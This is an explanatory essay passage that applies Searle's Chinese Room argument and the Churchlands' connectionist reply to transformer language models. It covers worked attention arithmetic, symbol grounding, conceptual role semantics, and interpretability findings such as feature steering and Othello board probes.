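That account concerns consciousness. Seth treats intelligence separately, and accepts that a good enough simulation of some kinds of intelligence may actually be intelligent, because intelligence depends largely on what a system does. He mentions only briefly that genuine understanding might require a body. His argument therefore supports Searle's view of understanding only if understanding requires consciousness, which Searle came to believe but did not argue for in 1990.

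### Closer to brains in one sense

By the Churchlands' standard, networks have come closer to brains since 1990, though not by imitating them more closely. The greatest progress in language came when engineers replaced recurrent networks with transformers, which train much faster on parallel chips. This success supports the Churchlands' preference for learned vector transformation over hand-written symbolic rules. But it counts against their suggestion that AI should advance by copying the nervous system, because transformers use language well without the feedback that the Churchlands considered so important.

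By Searle's standard, language models have come no closer to having minds. Extra layers, better training and higher scores for predicting brain activity change which computation a machine performs or what information it carries, but he holds that no computation by itself gives a machine the brain's power to cause a mind.

A machine could come closer to a brain in Searle's sense only by using different hardware, and even then nobody could measure the progress, because nobody knows which of the brain's physical powers matter. A complete artificial brain made of analog circuits like Mead's would have the organisation the Churchlands ask for. Searle could not rule out that it would think, since he allows that silicon might.

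## Running a transformer by hand in Searle's room

In 1990 no network could hold a conversation, so Searle and the Churchlands had to argue about an imaginary network. Language models now converse in Chinese and many other languages. Nearly all of them are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer does only arithmetic, so a person with enough time could run one on paper. Searle's thought experiment can therefore now use a kind of program that exists.

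### From text to the next token

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. Keller and Eisenmann describe a common scheme that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and numbers them 359, 71 and 66291. The pieces need not mean anything, and the numbers are arbitrary.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that the model replaces each token with a learned vector and adds another vector for the token's position. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" therefore give different inputs. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each with an attention stage and a feed-forward stage.

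In the attention stage, each token's vector takes in information from the others. The model multiplies every vector by learned weights to get three new ones, a query, a key and a value. To decide how much one token should draw on another, it computes:

score = (query of the first token · key of the second) / √*d*

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and *d* is the number of entries in a key. A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives shares that add up to 1. The model multiplies each value vector by its share and adds the results. It multiplies this sum by more weights and adds the result to the token's existing vector. When a model generates text, the sum for each token includes only the value vectors of that token and earlier ones.

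Keller and Eisenmann use the word "bat" to illustrate what this achieves. Suppose vectors have just two entries, one for sport and one for animals, and "baseball" is (3, 0) while "bat" is (1, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses the vectors themselves as the queries, keys and values, and omits the final multiplication. In "baseball bat", the score of "bat" is 3/√2, or 2.12, for "baseball" and 2/√2, or 1.41, for itself. Softmax turns these scores into shares of 0.67 and 0.33. The mixture is (2.34, 0.33), and adding it to (1, 1) gives (3.34, 1.33), so the sport entry for "bat" is now larger than the animal entry. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, and most have no meaning that anyone can name.

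The feed-forward stage processes each token's vector separately, using a small network with one hidden layer, much like those of the 1980s. Each hidden unit outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. In the example, a hidden unit could subtract the animal entry from the sport entry, get 2.01, and pass this to the animal entry through a weight of −0.5. That would lower the animal entry from 1.33 to about 0.33. If the animal entry for "bat" had been larger than the sport entry, the unit would have output 0 and changed nothing.

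After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The program takes the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It adds this token to the text and runs the network again to get the next one.

### The man with 200,000 volumes

To run a transformer by hand, the man in the room needs a table of its parameters (the weights and other learned numbers), instructions in English for the arithmetic, and a chart for converting Chinese characters into token numbers and back. He may also need dice for random draws. If the model has 10¹¹ parameters, a table with 1,000 numbers on a page and 500 pages in a volume fills 200,000 volumes.

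Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token, so the man has to do about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds. At one operation a second, without breaks, he needs:

2 × 10¹¹ / (3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 6,300 years per token

This leaves out steps that use no parameters, such as softmax, but they add little when the text is short. In Searle's 1990 example, someone asks the room for its favourite colour, and it answers that it prefers blue but also likes green a lot. If the question and answer come to 25 tokens, the exchange would take the man about 160,000 years. Many current models write out their working before they answer. With 10,000 tokens of working, he would need 63 million years, not far from the 100 million that Bourbaki guessed in 1990 for a single hard question.

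The man's work also differs in kind from his work in Searle's 1980 version. There, he follows rules such as taking a "squiggle-squiggle" sign from one basket and putting it next to a "squoggle-squoggle" sign from another. Such a rule is about particular Chinese characters, even though he doesn't know what they mean. In the transformer room, his instructions for arithmetic would be the same for a model that worked only in Finnish, and no entry in the table is a rule for using a character. He sees Chinese only when he converts the question into numbers and the answer back into characters, and he spends almost all of the 160,000 years multiplying and adding.

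If the man in Searle's room runs a transformer by hand, his ignorance of Chinese is weaker evidence that the process involves no understanding than it was when he matched Chinese characters. Someone who matched characters for years might have picked up some of the language, but a man doing sums would learn none whether or not the process as a whole involved understanding. The same is true of the man who turned valves in Searle's water-pipe example.

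Nobody wrote the table, either. Searle asks what could turn the shuffling of symbols into specifically Chinese thoughts, and he considers and rejects the answer that the programmers spoke Chinese. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) traces the rule book's abilities to its author's understanding. It argues that a Chinese speaker could ask the room to multiply any two numbers, so a list of answers would never be complete and the book would need general procedures. But the engineers who train a transformer provide neither the list nor the procedures, and they need not know Chinese. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. People who knew Chinese wrote most of that text, so human understanding still contributes, but through examples rather than instructions.

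### Comparing the transformer with the two machines of 1990

Transformers fit neither side's description exactly.

| | Searle's room | The Churchlands' brainlike machine | A transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of its abilities | Programmers write rules | Training adjusts weights | Training adjusts weights |
| What it works on | Discrete symbols | Vectors | Vectors inside, discrete tokens going in and out |
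| Order of work | One step at a time | Many units at once | Many units at once, but one new token at a time |
| Feedback | Rules apply to earlier results | Later stages send signals back to earlier ones | Only through the text it generates |
| Hardware | Anything that can run the program | Parallel, possibly analog | Digital chips |

Searle can say that nothing important has changed. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes, he framed his argument so that it would not depend on the technology of the time. A transformer is plainly a program, and the man in the room can carry out every step without knowing what any of the numbers mean. In 1990 the Churchlands could point to brains and analog chips as vector transformers that were not digital computers, but that reply does not work for a language model. A transformer gives Searle no new evidence for his axiom that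 syntax is never sufficient for semantics, but it removes some doubt about whether the axiom, if true, applies to neural networks.

The Churchlands can say that the transformer vindicates their account of how an intelligent machine would work. They wrote that people can train a network to compute a function they are "unable to specify", provided they have examples of it. Nobody can specify the function that maps any Chinese question to a sensible answer, yet training on examples has produced a good approximation. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe transformers as performing parallel, fixed-depth computation over continuous vectors "rather than discrete symbolic recursion over strings", which is almost the same contrast the Churchlands drew between brains and classical machines.

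The success of transformers with language makes it harder for the Churchlands to agree with Searle that nothing in the room understands Chinese. If the man works from a transformer's weights, the room runs something much closer to the architecture they recommended. They would have to accept that it might understand Chinese, or explain which difference between a transformer and a brain prevents it from understanding.

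The Churchlands could point out that a transformer, unlike a brain, has no feedback during each pass. They thought feedback helps to keep a brain active on its own. A transformer does nothing between messages, so the man in the room could stop working until the next one arrived.

They could also point out that the model was trained on text, since they thought that meaning extends beyond language. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (Popescu-Belis, 2026) describes language models' knowledge as disembodied. Many recent models also accept images and sound, which makes them less different from humans in this respect but doesn't give them bodies.

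Critics who think a running program could understand have less to revise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy already lists ChatGPT among its examples of virtual agents. David Cole imagined a program that answered as one person in Chinese and another in Korean. This is now easy to approximate, because the text at the start of a conversation can determine which character a language model plays. The man would use the same 200,000 volumes for both characters. This supports Cole's view that neither speaker is the same thing as the system, but it doesn't show that either is more than a fictional character.

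### Whether feeding text back restores symbol manipulation

The hardest problem for the Churchlands is that a transformer produces discrete tokens and takes them back as input. The man in the room could throw away all his calculations after each token and lose only time, because he could redo them from the text. The text is therefore the only record he has to keep, and it consists entirely of symbols.

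Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, compared this loop with a Lag system, a symbol-manipulating machine from 1963. At each step, a Lag system finds the rule that matches the start of a string, adds that rule's symbols to the end, and deletes the first symbol. Schuurmans and colleagues proved that for any language model that always gives the same response to the same text, there is a Lag system that reproduces its output. That Lag system needs one rule for every text that could fill the model's context window, the stretch of text the model can take in at once.

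A rule book like Searle's, which pairs strings of symbols with strings of symbols, therefore exists in principle for every such model. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000, it would contain about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ rules. *Representation in large language models* (2025) examines whether language models work as look-up tables. They can't be storing this one, because 10¹¹ parameters are far too few to hold it. The Lag system matches only the model's outputs, and the Churchlands insist that it matters how a machine produces them.

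The text that a model feeds back to itself also helps it compute. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, discuss simple problems that transformers provably can't solve in general if they must answer immediately. These include checking whether a path connects two points in a network, and simulating a machine with a fixed number of states. Tracking five cups through a long series of swaps is an example of the second. A model that writes down the new order after each swap can read it on the next pass and continue from it. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) describes such text as approximating recurrence, with tokens carrying partial sums or counters from one pass to the next. The loop therefore supplies some of the feedback the Churchlands wanted, but through symbols.

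A transformer can imitate a Turing machine if it writes out enough steps. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves this for transformers whose weights take only three values. The transformer writes one token for each step of the Turing machine, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the movement of its head. The two-rule machine that turns three 1s into four would need four of these tokens.

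That proof uses specially constructed weights, but Schuurmans and colleagues also tested a trained model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They found a Lag system with 2,027 rules that can simulate a universal Turing machine, and wrote a prompt that got Gemini to apply every rule correctly. They conclude that the model is a general-purpose computer, provided that the surrounding loop can handle a string of unlimited length. Gemini carries out instructions that it receives as text, whereas the network Smolensky could only propose in 1988 would have stored its instructions.

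Transformers can therefore manipulate symbols according to rules, but this doesn't make the calculation behind each token symbolic. A person doing long division also writes down digits and reads them back, but this doesn't show that her neurons follow rules about digits. The Churchlands allowed for this when they called symbol manipulation a skill that a network might learn. However, a person can also keep things in mind without writing them down. A transformer carries forward only the text and results it could recompute from the text from one token to the next, so symbols are more central to how it works than the Churchlands' description of networks suggests.

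The processing inside a transformer may also be partly symbolic. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) argues that language models support both continuous and nearly discrete processing. Even a single sigmoid unit can do both, since it acts almost like a switch when its input is far from the threshold.

Engineers could also have the models generate continuous vectors instead of discrete tokens. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) proposes this, arguing that discrete tokens limit the efficiency of language models. The change would bring the models closer to the Churchlands' description, but it would make no difference to Searle, because the man in the room could copy a list of numbers into his next calculation as easily as a token.

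### Fluent language before animal skills

Popescu-Belis asks who could have predicted, even at the beginning of 2022, how well ChatGPT would converse by the end of that year. Searle had granted from the start that a computer might answer as well as a native speaker, so fluent machines don't count against his argument. But he pictured programmers writing the rule book. ChatGPT came instead from connectionist research, which he had discussed only briefly and whose results he had called "still modest."

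The Churchlands backed the right approach but expected it to have different strengths from the ones it has shown. Their examples of what brainlike machines should do well are everyday animal skills, such as spotting and escaping predators, and don't include conversation. They were partly right about perception, since deep networks made dramatic progress in computer vision before they became fluent in language. Acting in the world has proved harder. According to Popescu-Belis, many fundamental problems remain in connecting language models to the sensors and motors of robots and cars.

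The Churchlands also left long serial calculations to classical machines. They didn't anticipate that a network could do some of these calculations by writing out the steps and reading them back.

The way language models learn helps explain why fluency came first. Popescu-Belis estimates that young children hear at most a few thousand words a day, but they learn from constant interaction with other people. The largest models train on as much text as the biggest public libraries hold. People had already written that text for one another, but nobody had kept a comparable record of how to move a body.

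## Whether a language model's processing amounts to meaning

The Churchlands used the luminous room to advise people to wait for research before deciding whether symbol manipulation could produce meaning. A machine that merely converses in Chinese wouldn't settle the question, since Searle's imaginary room already does that. Maxwell's theory succeeded because it explained known facts about light, such as its speed. A comparable theory of meaning would use the way a system works to explain how different words can mean the same thing, how a thought can be about something and still be wrong about it, and how a thought's content affects what someone infers from it.

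Researchers have begun to find possible parts of such an explanation inside language models, but they disagree about what these findings show. *Large Language Models Understanding* (Nissani, 2025) cites surveys in which researchers are split about evenly over whether these models understand.

### Fluency without understanding

Searle's supporters can accept any demonstration of fluency and say they expected it. Searle himself responded to new machines this way. After IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that Watson had not understood the questions or its own answers, and did not know it had won. In a 2014 essay for The New York Review of Books, he dismissed fears that superintelligent machines might turn against people, because he thought computers have no beliefs, desires or motives. He also gave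 a lecture at Google on consciousness and AI, which Talks at Google (2022) released as a podcast.

By 2010, Searle was stating his conclusion differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that running a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality". It adds that his original argument, which was about understanding, does not directly support the claim about consciousness.

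These remarks all came before ChatGPT. Searle died in 2025, and Philosophy Now's obituary, *John Searle (1932–2025)*, applies his argument to language models on his behalf. J. Mark Bishop does the same on the podcast Pondering AI. In *We Are All Living in Searle’s Chinese Room*, Mishra (2025) writes that he once found the writer Douglas Hofstadter's optimism about AI compelling, but now thinks that Searle might have been right and that language models are real-life Chinese rooms.

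Searle assumed for the sake of argument that a program could hold a good conversation, and his opponents assumed it too. Fluent language models confirm only that shared assumption, so they are not evidence for Searle. His supporters cannot use a model's mistakes as evidence either, because his argument was about a room whose answers contain no mistakes.

Some critics add that a language model only predicts the next word. Keller and Eisenmann quote one who says that such models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings" according to how often the strings occur together, and reply that a simple goal can lead to complicated processing. Natural selection favors only traits that help animals survive and reproduce, yet it produced animals that defend territory and form friendships. This reply shows that next-word prediction is a bad reason to deny that models understand, but it doesn't affect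 Searle's argument, which covers complicated programs as well as simple ones.

### The robot reply

The man in the room doesn't know which Chinese word means "hamburger". Most people know what the English word means because they have seen or eaten hamburgers, or because someone has described them in terms of familiar things. Defenders of the robot reply therefore accept that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but propose putting it in a robot with cameras, microphones, wheels and arms. It could then learn words as a child does, by seeing and handling things.

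Searle answered that sensors would only give the computer more symbols. He imagined a ticker tape in the corner of the room that prints binary digits, which the rule book tells the man how to use. The digits come from a video camera, but the man doesn't know this. He has more work to do but still learns no Chinese.

The tape shows that the man would not learn what the symbols mean. But many defenders of the robot reply think a symbol's meaning depends on its causes, which the man can't see from inside the room. If hamburgers regularly cause a certain symbol to appear, the symbol might refer to hamburgers whether or not he knows it. People often use words without knowing what fixes their reference. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms. Searle rejected this view and continued to treat meaning as subjective.

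Jerry Fodor accepted a version of the robot reply in 1980. He agreed with Searle that running the brain's program is not enough for having beliefs, but thought a computer might have them if it had the right causal connections to the world. Nobody knows which connections those are, and Fodor said Searle had shown only that a man passing symbols around inside the robot is not one of them.

The robot reply is also incompatible with strong AI as Searle defined it. If meaning requires the right causes outside the machine, two machines could run the same program while only one of them understood. The philosopher Tim Crane drew this conclusion, writing that in that case thinking can't be simply symbol manipulation.

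### Harnad's symbol grounding problem

Stevan Harnad, who defended Searle's argument against the systems reply, set out the standard version of the demand for links to the world in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry defines unknown characters with more unknown characters, so the learner never reaches a meaning. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually decipher the dictionary, as code-breakers do, but no one could learn a first language from it.

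Harnad proposed that the most basic symbols get their meaning from the senses. A system would store what horses look like, learn to detect the features that separate horses from other things, and attach the name "horse" to the result. Once it had "horse" and "stripes", it could learn "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes" without having seen a zebra. He thought neural networks were good candidates for learning the features, so the system would be partly connectionist and partly symbolic.

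Harnad and his colleagues later estimated how many words need this kind of grounding. They treated dictionaries as networks in which links run to each word from the words that define it. In 2016 they reported that about 1% of a dictionary's words were enough to define all the rest, either directly or through a series of definitions. A person who learned that 1% from experience could in principle learn the rest from words alone.

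A language model trained only on text lacks even the 1%. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad therefore says that ChatGPT doesn't understand, but he admits that its abilities surprised him and that nobody fully knows how it does so well. He suggests, among other explanations, that the arrangement of words in its training text reflects some of the structure of the world because the text was written by people whose words are grounded.

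Harnad doesn't think grounding would be enough either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 2012 that a robot with grounded symbols might still lack the feeling of understanding. This brings him closer to Searle's later position and means connecting a language model to cameras and motors would not settle the question for him.

### The octopus and the bear

The best-known application of grounding to language models comes from the 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how one person will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and answers in that person's place.

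The octopus can manage small talk. Then a bear attacks the remaining speaker, who reports having some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say that the octopus could not help, because it does not know what the words "bear" and "stick" refer to. They gave a similar request to GPT-2, a language model of the time, and it produced no useful advice.

Current language models readily suggest what to do with the sticks. They have trained on a vast number of texts, including many about bears and weapons, whereas Bender and Koller's octopus had overheard only two people. Bender and Koller therefore underestimated how much useful knowledge a system can get from text alone. Their main argument doesn't depend on the prediction. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and point out that text contains only the expressions. But a reader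 can sometimes work out intentions from enough text, so this definition doesn't by itself show that a model can't do the same.

Some later failures fit the grounding view better. In a standard psychological test, someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the subject must say what this person thinks is inside. Keller and Eisenmann describe how the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the test in 2023 by making the bag transparent. The language model GPT-3.5 often answered as if the person still believed the label. Other researchers found in 2025 that models made far fewer of these errors when told that people can see what is inside a transparent bag.

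A model that has never seen through a plastic bag may lack knowledge that people take for granted, but a sentence or two can often supply it. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could AI ever truly understand* gives the example of "tickle", which ChatGPT can use correctly although it can't feel the sensation, and no description would let it feel one. But people who have been blind from birth know that orange is more like red than like blue, and it would be strange to say that their colour words mean nothing.

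### Meaning as a position among other states

Knowing that orange is close to red means knowing a relation, and some philosophers think meaning consists mainly of such relations. On a conceptual role account, a symbol's meaning depends on how it combines with other symbols and what a thinker infers from it. Someone understands "and", for instance, if she infers both "it is cold" and "it is raining" from "it is cold and it is raining", and infers the longer sentence from the other two. Nothing outside her needs to correspond to "and" for her to understand it. The account is less convincing for "hamburger", so Ned Block and others proposed that meaning has two parts, a role in thought and a link to the world.

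Paul Churchland developed a theory of this kind for neural networks and last set it out in full in *Plato's Camera* (2012). As his former student Matthew Brown explains on the Blog of the APA, Churchland treats a layer's possible activations as a space with one dimension for each unit. Training turns this space into a map of similarities and differences. In a network that learns to classify faces as male or female, typical male and female faces occupy separate regions, and ambiguous faces lie near the border. For Churchland, a concept is a region of the map, and thinking is movement from one map to another.

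Language models also represent words as positions in a space. Popescu-Belis describes the usual measure of similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The table gives made-up vectors for three words in two small networks.

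| | "grizzly" | "polar bear" | "sandal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | (4, 1) | (4, 0) | (1, 4) |
| Network 2 | (−1, 4) | (0, 4) | (−4, 1) |

In network 1, the cosine between "grizzly" and "polar bear" is 16 / (√17 × 4), or 0.97. The cosine between "grizzly" and "sandal" is 8/17, or 0.47, and between "polar bear" and "sandal" it is 0.24. Network 2 has the same cosines because its vectors are network 1's vectors rotated by 90 degrees. According to Churchland's theory, the two networks have the same concepts, even though no word has the same vector in both.

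### Fodor and Lepore's objection

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked this theory in the 1990s by asking what the dimensions stand for. If the first number in network 1 measures how furry something is, the theory has assumed a meaning when it was supposed to explain one. If the number measures nothing in particular, it is unclear why two states that are close together in the space should be similar in meaning. They also argued that the theory couldn't compare what two people mean, because their brains have different numbers of neurons and their experience of bears is never quite the same.

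To answer the point about comparison, Churchland cited an experiment by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell. They trained networks to sort colours, varying the number of hidden units and the input coding. For each network, they measured the distance between its internal states for every pair of colours, then checked whether pairs far apart in one network were also far apart in the others. The patterns of distances were similar even in networks with different numbers of dimensions. The theory can therefore be used to compare networks without matching their dimensions one by one.

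Later research extended this result to language. In 2017 Alexis Conneau and colleagues trained word vectors separately on English and French text, then looked for a rotation to line up the two spaces without using a dictionary. After the rotation, the closest French word was a correct translation for about 82% of the English test words. For English and Chinese, the figure was about a third.

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a single representation of the world. They gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models, then checked whether each item had the same nearest neighbours in both. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the best score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers asked whether this counts as a strong match.

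These results answer part of Fodor and Lepore's objection, but they don't show that similar arrangements are enough for meaning. The three NETtalk networks also organised letters and sounds in nearly the same way, and nobody thinks they understood English. Brown suggests that, for Churchland, reasoning "just is the transformation of vectors" in a space that maps the relevant subject. A defender of this view has to explain why a language model's larger map is enough for meaning when NETtalk's small one isn't.

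### The argument from ambiguity

Nissani argues that no amount of information about relations among words could give a language model meanings. In his simplified picture, a human speaker has a set of concepts, a vocabulary, and a mapping that pairs each concept with one word. The concepts and the mapping influence how likely one word is to follow another. A language model receives the vocabulary and learns these probabilities, but it never learns the concepts or the mapping.

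Nissani then imagines a second community in a completely different world, perhaps one of intelligent ants. The ants share no concepts with humans, but they happen to have the same number of concepts, and their words follow one another with the same probabilities. Since the choice of words is arbitrary, the ants could also use the same words as humans. A model trained on human text would then be identical to one trained on ant text, so nothing in the model could determine whether a word stands for the human concept or the ant one. Nissani concludes that the words have no meaning for the model.

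The weakest step is the coincidence in the probabilities, which Nissani defends with the principle that whatever exists is possible. But their occurrence in human language shows only that human concepts can produce them, and gives no reason to think that a completely different set of concepts could. The word "bear" often occurs near "den", "honey" and "hibernate" because of what bears do. John McCarthy's objection to reading a Chinese conversation as a stock-market forecast applies here too.

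Partial ambiguity is more plausible. A model trained only on novels might have no way to determine which direction is "left" and which is "right", but this does not affect most of its vocabulary.

Even a perfect coincidence would not show that the words lack meaning. Putnam argued that internal states alone don't fix what words refer to, even in a brain. He imagined a brain in a vat whose neurons receive signals from a computer. It might have the same internal states as an ordinary brain, but he argued that its word "vat" would not refer to vats, because it has had no contact with any. If Putnam is right, Nissani's example shows that a model's words would need a connection to the world to refer to things in it, and they might have one through the people who wrote its training text.

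Nissani also says that language models lack anything like the brain's representations of concepts. He cites recordings of single human neurons that respond to one person, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston, presented in several forms. But researchers have found something similar in language models.

### Concepts shared across languages

Single units in a language model are usually hard to interpret. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for the units of a smaller model, GPT-2 XL. The explanations were good for just over 1,000 of about 307,000 units. Researchers have had more success interpreting features, which are patterns of activity across many units.

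In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a network to represent the activity of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet as a combination of a small number of features, chosen from a set of up to 34 million. One feature was active when the text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian or several other languages. When the researchers set this feature to a very high value, the model described itself as the bridge.

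A year later, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the same company asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used many of the same features in all three languages, including some for smallness and some for opposites, while other features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model produced a synonym in each language.

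The researchers also traced how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Keller and Eisenmann report that it first activates features for Texas and then uses them to reach "Austin". When the researchers substituted features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The features therefore affect what the model does next, much as the content of a thought affects what a person infers.

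This is good evidence against the idea that a model connects only particular strings of letters. Searle's supporters could accept it and still deny that the model understands anything. The International Code of Signals, they could say, uses the same combination of flags for a message in several languages, yet the code book understands none of them. They would add that researchers named the model's features by looking at which texts activated them, and already knew what those texts meant. But a code book doesn't use its entries to work anything out, so a closer comparison is a person who reasons from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Searle needs his axiom about syntax to explain why only the person means anything by those steps.

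### A board nobody showed the network

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues tested whether a network can build an internal model of a situation from a description. They trained a small transformer on 20 million random games of Othello, in which players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. The network received only lists of moves, with no rules or description of the board, and had to predict a legal next move. After training, its top prediction was illegal about 0.01% of the time.

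The researchers then trained a small network, called a probe, to work out the state of each square from the transformer's activations. The probe was wrong for 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% with a transformer that had random weights. They also changed the activations so that the probe's output for a chosen square switched to a disc of the other colour. The transformer then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced it.

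This first probe was a network with a hidden layer, so it might have computed part of the board position itself. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that weighted sums were enough if the probe classified discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white.

The altered boards matter because they resemble false beliefs. After the change, the network acts as if a square holds a disc that isn't there. Any theory of meaning has to explain how a state can misrepresent something, and here researchers can cause the error on purpose.

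The Othello experiment is less informative about reference to physical things. An Othello game is a formal object that its list of moves fully determines, whereas no description fully determines a bear. Searle could also say that the activations represent a board only to the researchers, as a road map represents roads only to someone who can read it. Unlike a map, though, the activations are used without anyone reading them, because later layers of the network use them to choose moves. He would reply that the network can use a structure without understanding what it stands for.

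### True and false statements

Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2024 study in which Lennart Bürger and colleagues searched language models' activations for information about truth. The researchers recorded activations for statements that were clearly true or clearly false, then looked for a weighted sum that would separate the two groups. After some further processing, a classifier based on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B correctly labeled 94% of new statements. Later layers were less useful, so a model may give a false answer even though its earlier layers contained information about the truth.

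Keller and Eisenmann take this to mean that the model determines whether a statement is true. A more cautious reading is that its activations contain information from which someone else can determine this. Unlike the Othello and Dallas experiments, a successful classifier doesn't by itself show that the model uses the information. Searle's supporters could also point out that people supplied the labels "true" and "false" to train the classifier, but the same weighted sum worked for statements those people hadn't labelled. The model must therefore treat true statements alike in some respect, though this could be something that usually goes with truth, such as how often people assert similar things.

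### Images, sound and bodies

Keller and Eisenmann explain that language models that accept pictures and sound convert them into tokens. Searle's ticker tape describes the result fairly accurately, since the man running such a model by hand would receive more lists of numbers and would not know that they came from a camera.

For anyone who thinks that meaning depends on causes, however, pictures matter, because a bear affects a photograph through light, without anybody describing it in words. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had identified their features using text alone. The same internal pattern was therefore connected to the bridge's name and, through a camera, to the bridge itself.

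Pictures can't remove every ambiguity. If someone swapped "left" and "right" in all the captions and also reversed all the photographs, a model trained on the result couldn't detect the change. But a person who had always worn reversing lenses would be in a similar position, and nobody would conclude that her words meant nothing.

Harnad and other defenders of the robot reply want a system to act as well as receive pictures. Patricia Churchland also emphasises action. In Jones-Dilworth's *Q&A with Dr. Patricia Churchland*, she calls language models "amazing in their capacity for sophisticated language use" and says that they far outperform programming strategies. She insists that artificial networks "are not programmed", because they learn from examples. Searle would still call them programs. Churchland nevertheless thinks that brains are very different from these networks. A cortex without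 the older parts of the brain could not even swat a fly, and she considers controlling movement a harder problem than using language.

In *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography* (2024), Patricia Churchland writes that AI systems have no motivations or emotions and don't have to find food, escape or look after young. She believes that intelligence evolved to help animals control their movements. She leaves open whether AI differs from the intelligence of a rat or a monkey in kind or only in degree. In the same year, she, Lyle Muller and Terrence Sejnowski suggested that waves of activity travelling across the cortex might combine recent inputs somewhat as a transformer combines words. She therefore treats transformers as a possible source of ideas about the brain, but doesn't claim that they understand.

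### Whether any result could count against Searle

Searle's supporters hold that computation is never enough for meaning. They can therefore answer every finding about a model's internal states in the same way, by saying that it only describes more of the computation. This raises the question of whether anything could count against their view.

Searle would say that no discovery about programs should count against his claim that syntax is insufficient for semantics, because he regards it as a logical truth, and nobody expects an experiment to refute a logical truth. This defence works only if the claim is a logical truth, which the luminous room gives reason to doubt. The defence also implies that no discovery about programs could count in favour of the claim, so the shortcomings of language models don't support Searle.

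According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle agreed that people could reasonably attribute understanding to a robot that behaved exactly like a human being. But he thought they would withdraw that judgement as soon as they learned that the robot worked by running a program. On his view, nothing they later learned about the program would restore it.

Linking understanding to consciousness makes the problem worse. The encyclopedia considers a being that behaves just like a person but has no experiences. If understanding requires experience, nobody could tell from outside whether this being understood English. Natural selection couldn't favour real understanding over an equally useful imitation, so it would be hard to explain why humans evolved it. Searle could answer that experience may be a by-product of how brains produce intelligent behaviour, but then it would be doubtful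 that experience contributes anything to what people do with words.

Searle's view of brains is easier to test. If neuroscientists discovered how neurons produce meaning, they could look for the same process in a machine. That process might consist of representations like those in the Othello network, connected to the world through senses and movement. Searle could then still deny that a program has meaning, but he could no longer point to a known fact about neurons to explain the difference.

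The grounding view predicts that training on text will leave gaps in what language models can do. Bender and Koller expected one such gap in their bear-attack example, but training on more text closed it. Tests with transparent bags exposed another, which a short explanation often closed. The view's remaining claim, that a system could do everything a speaker can and still not mean anything, is no easier to test than Searle's.
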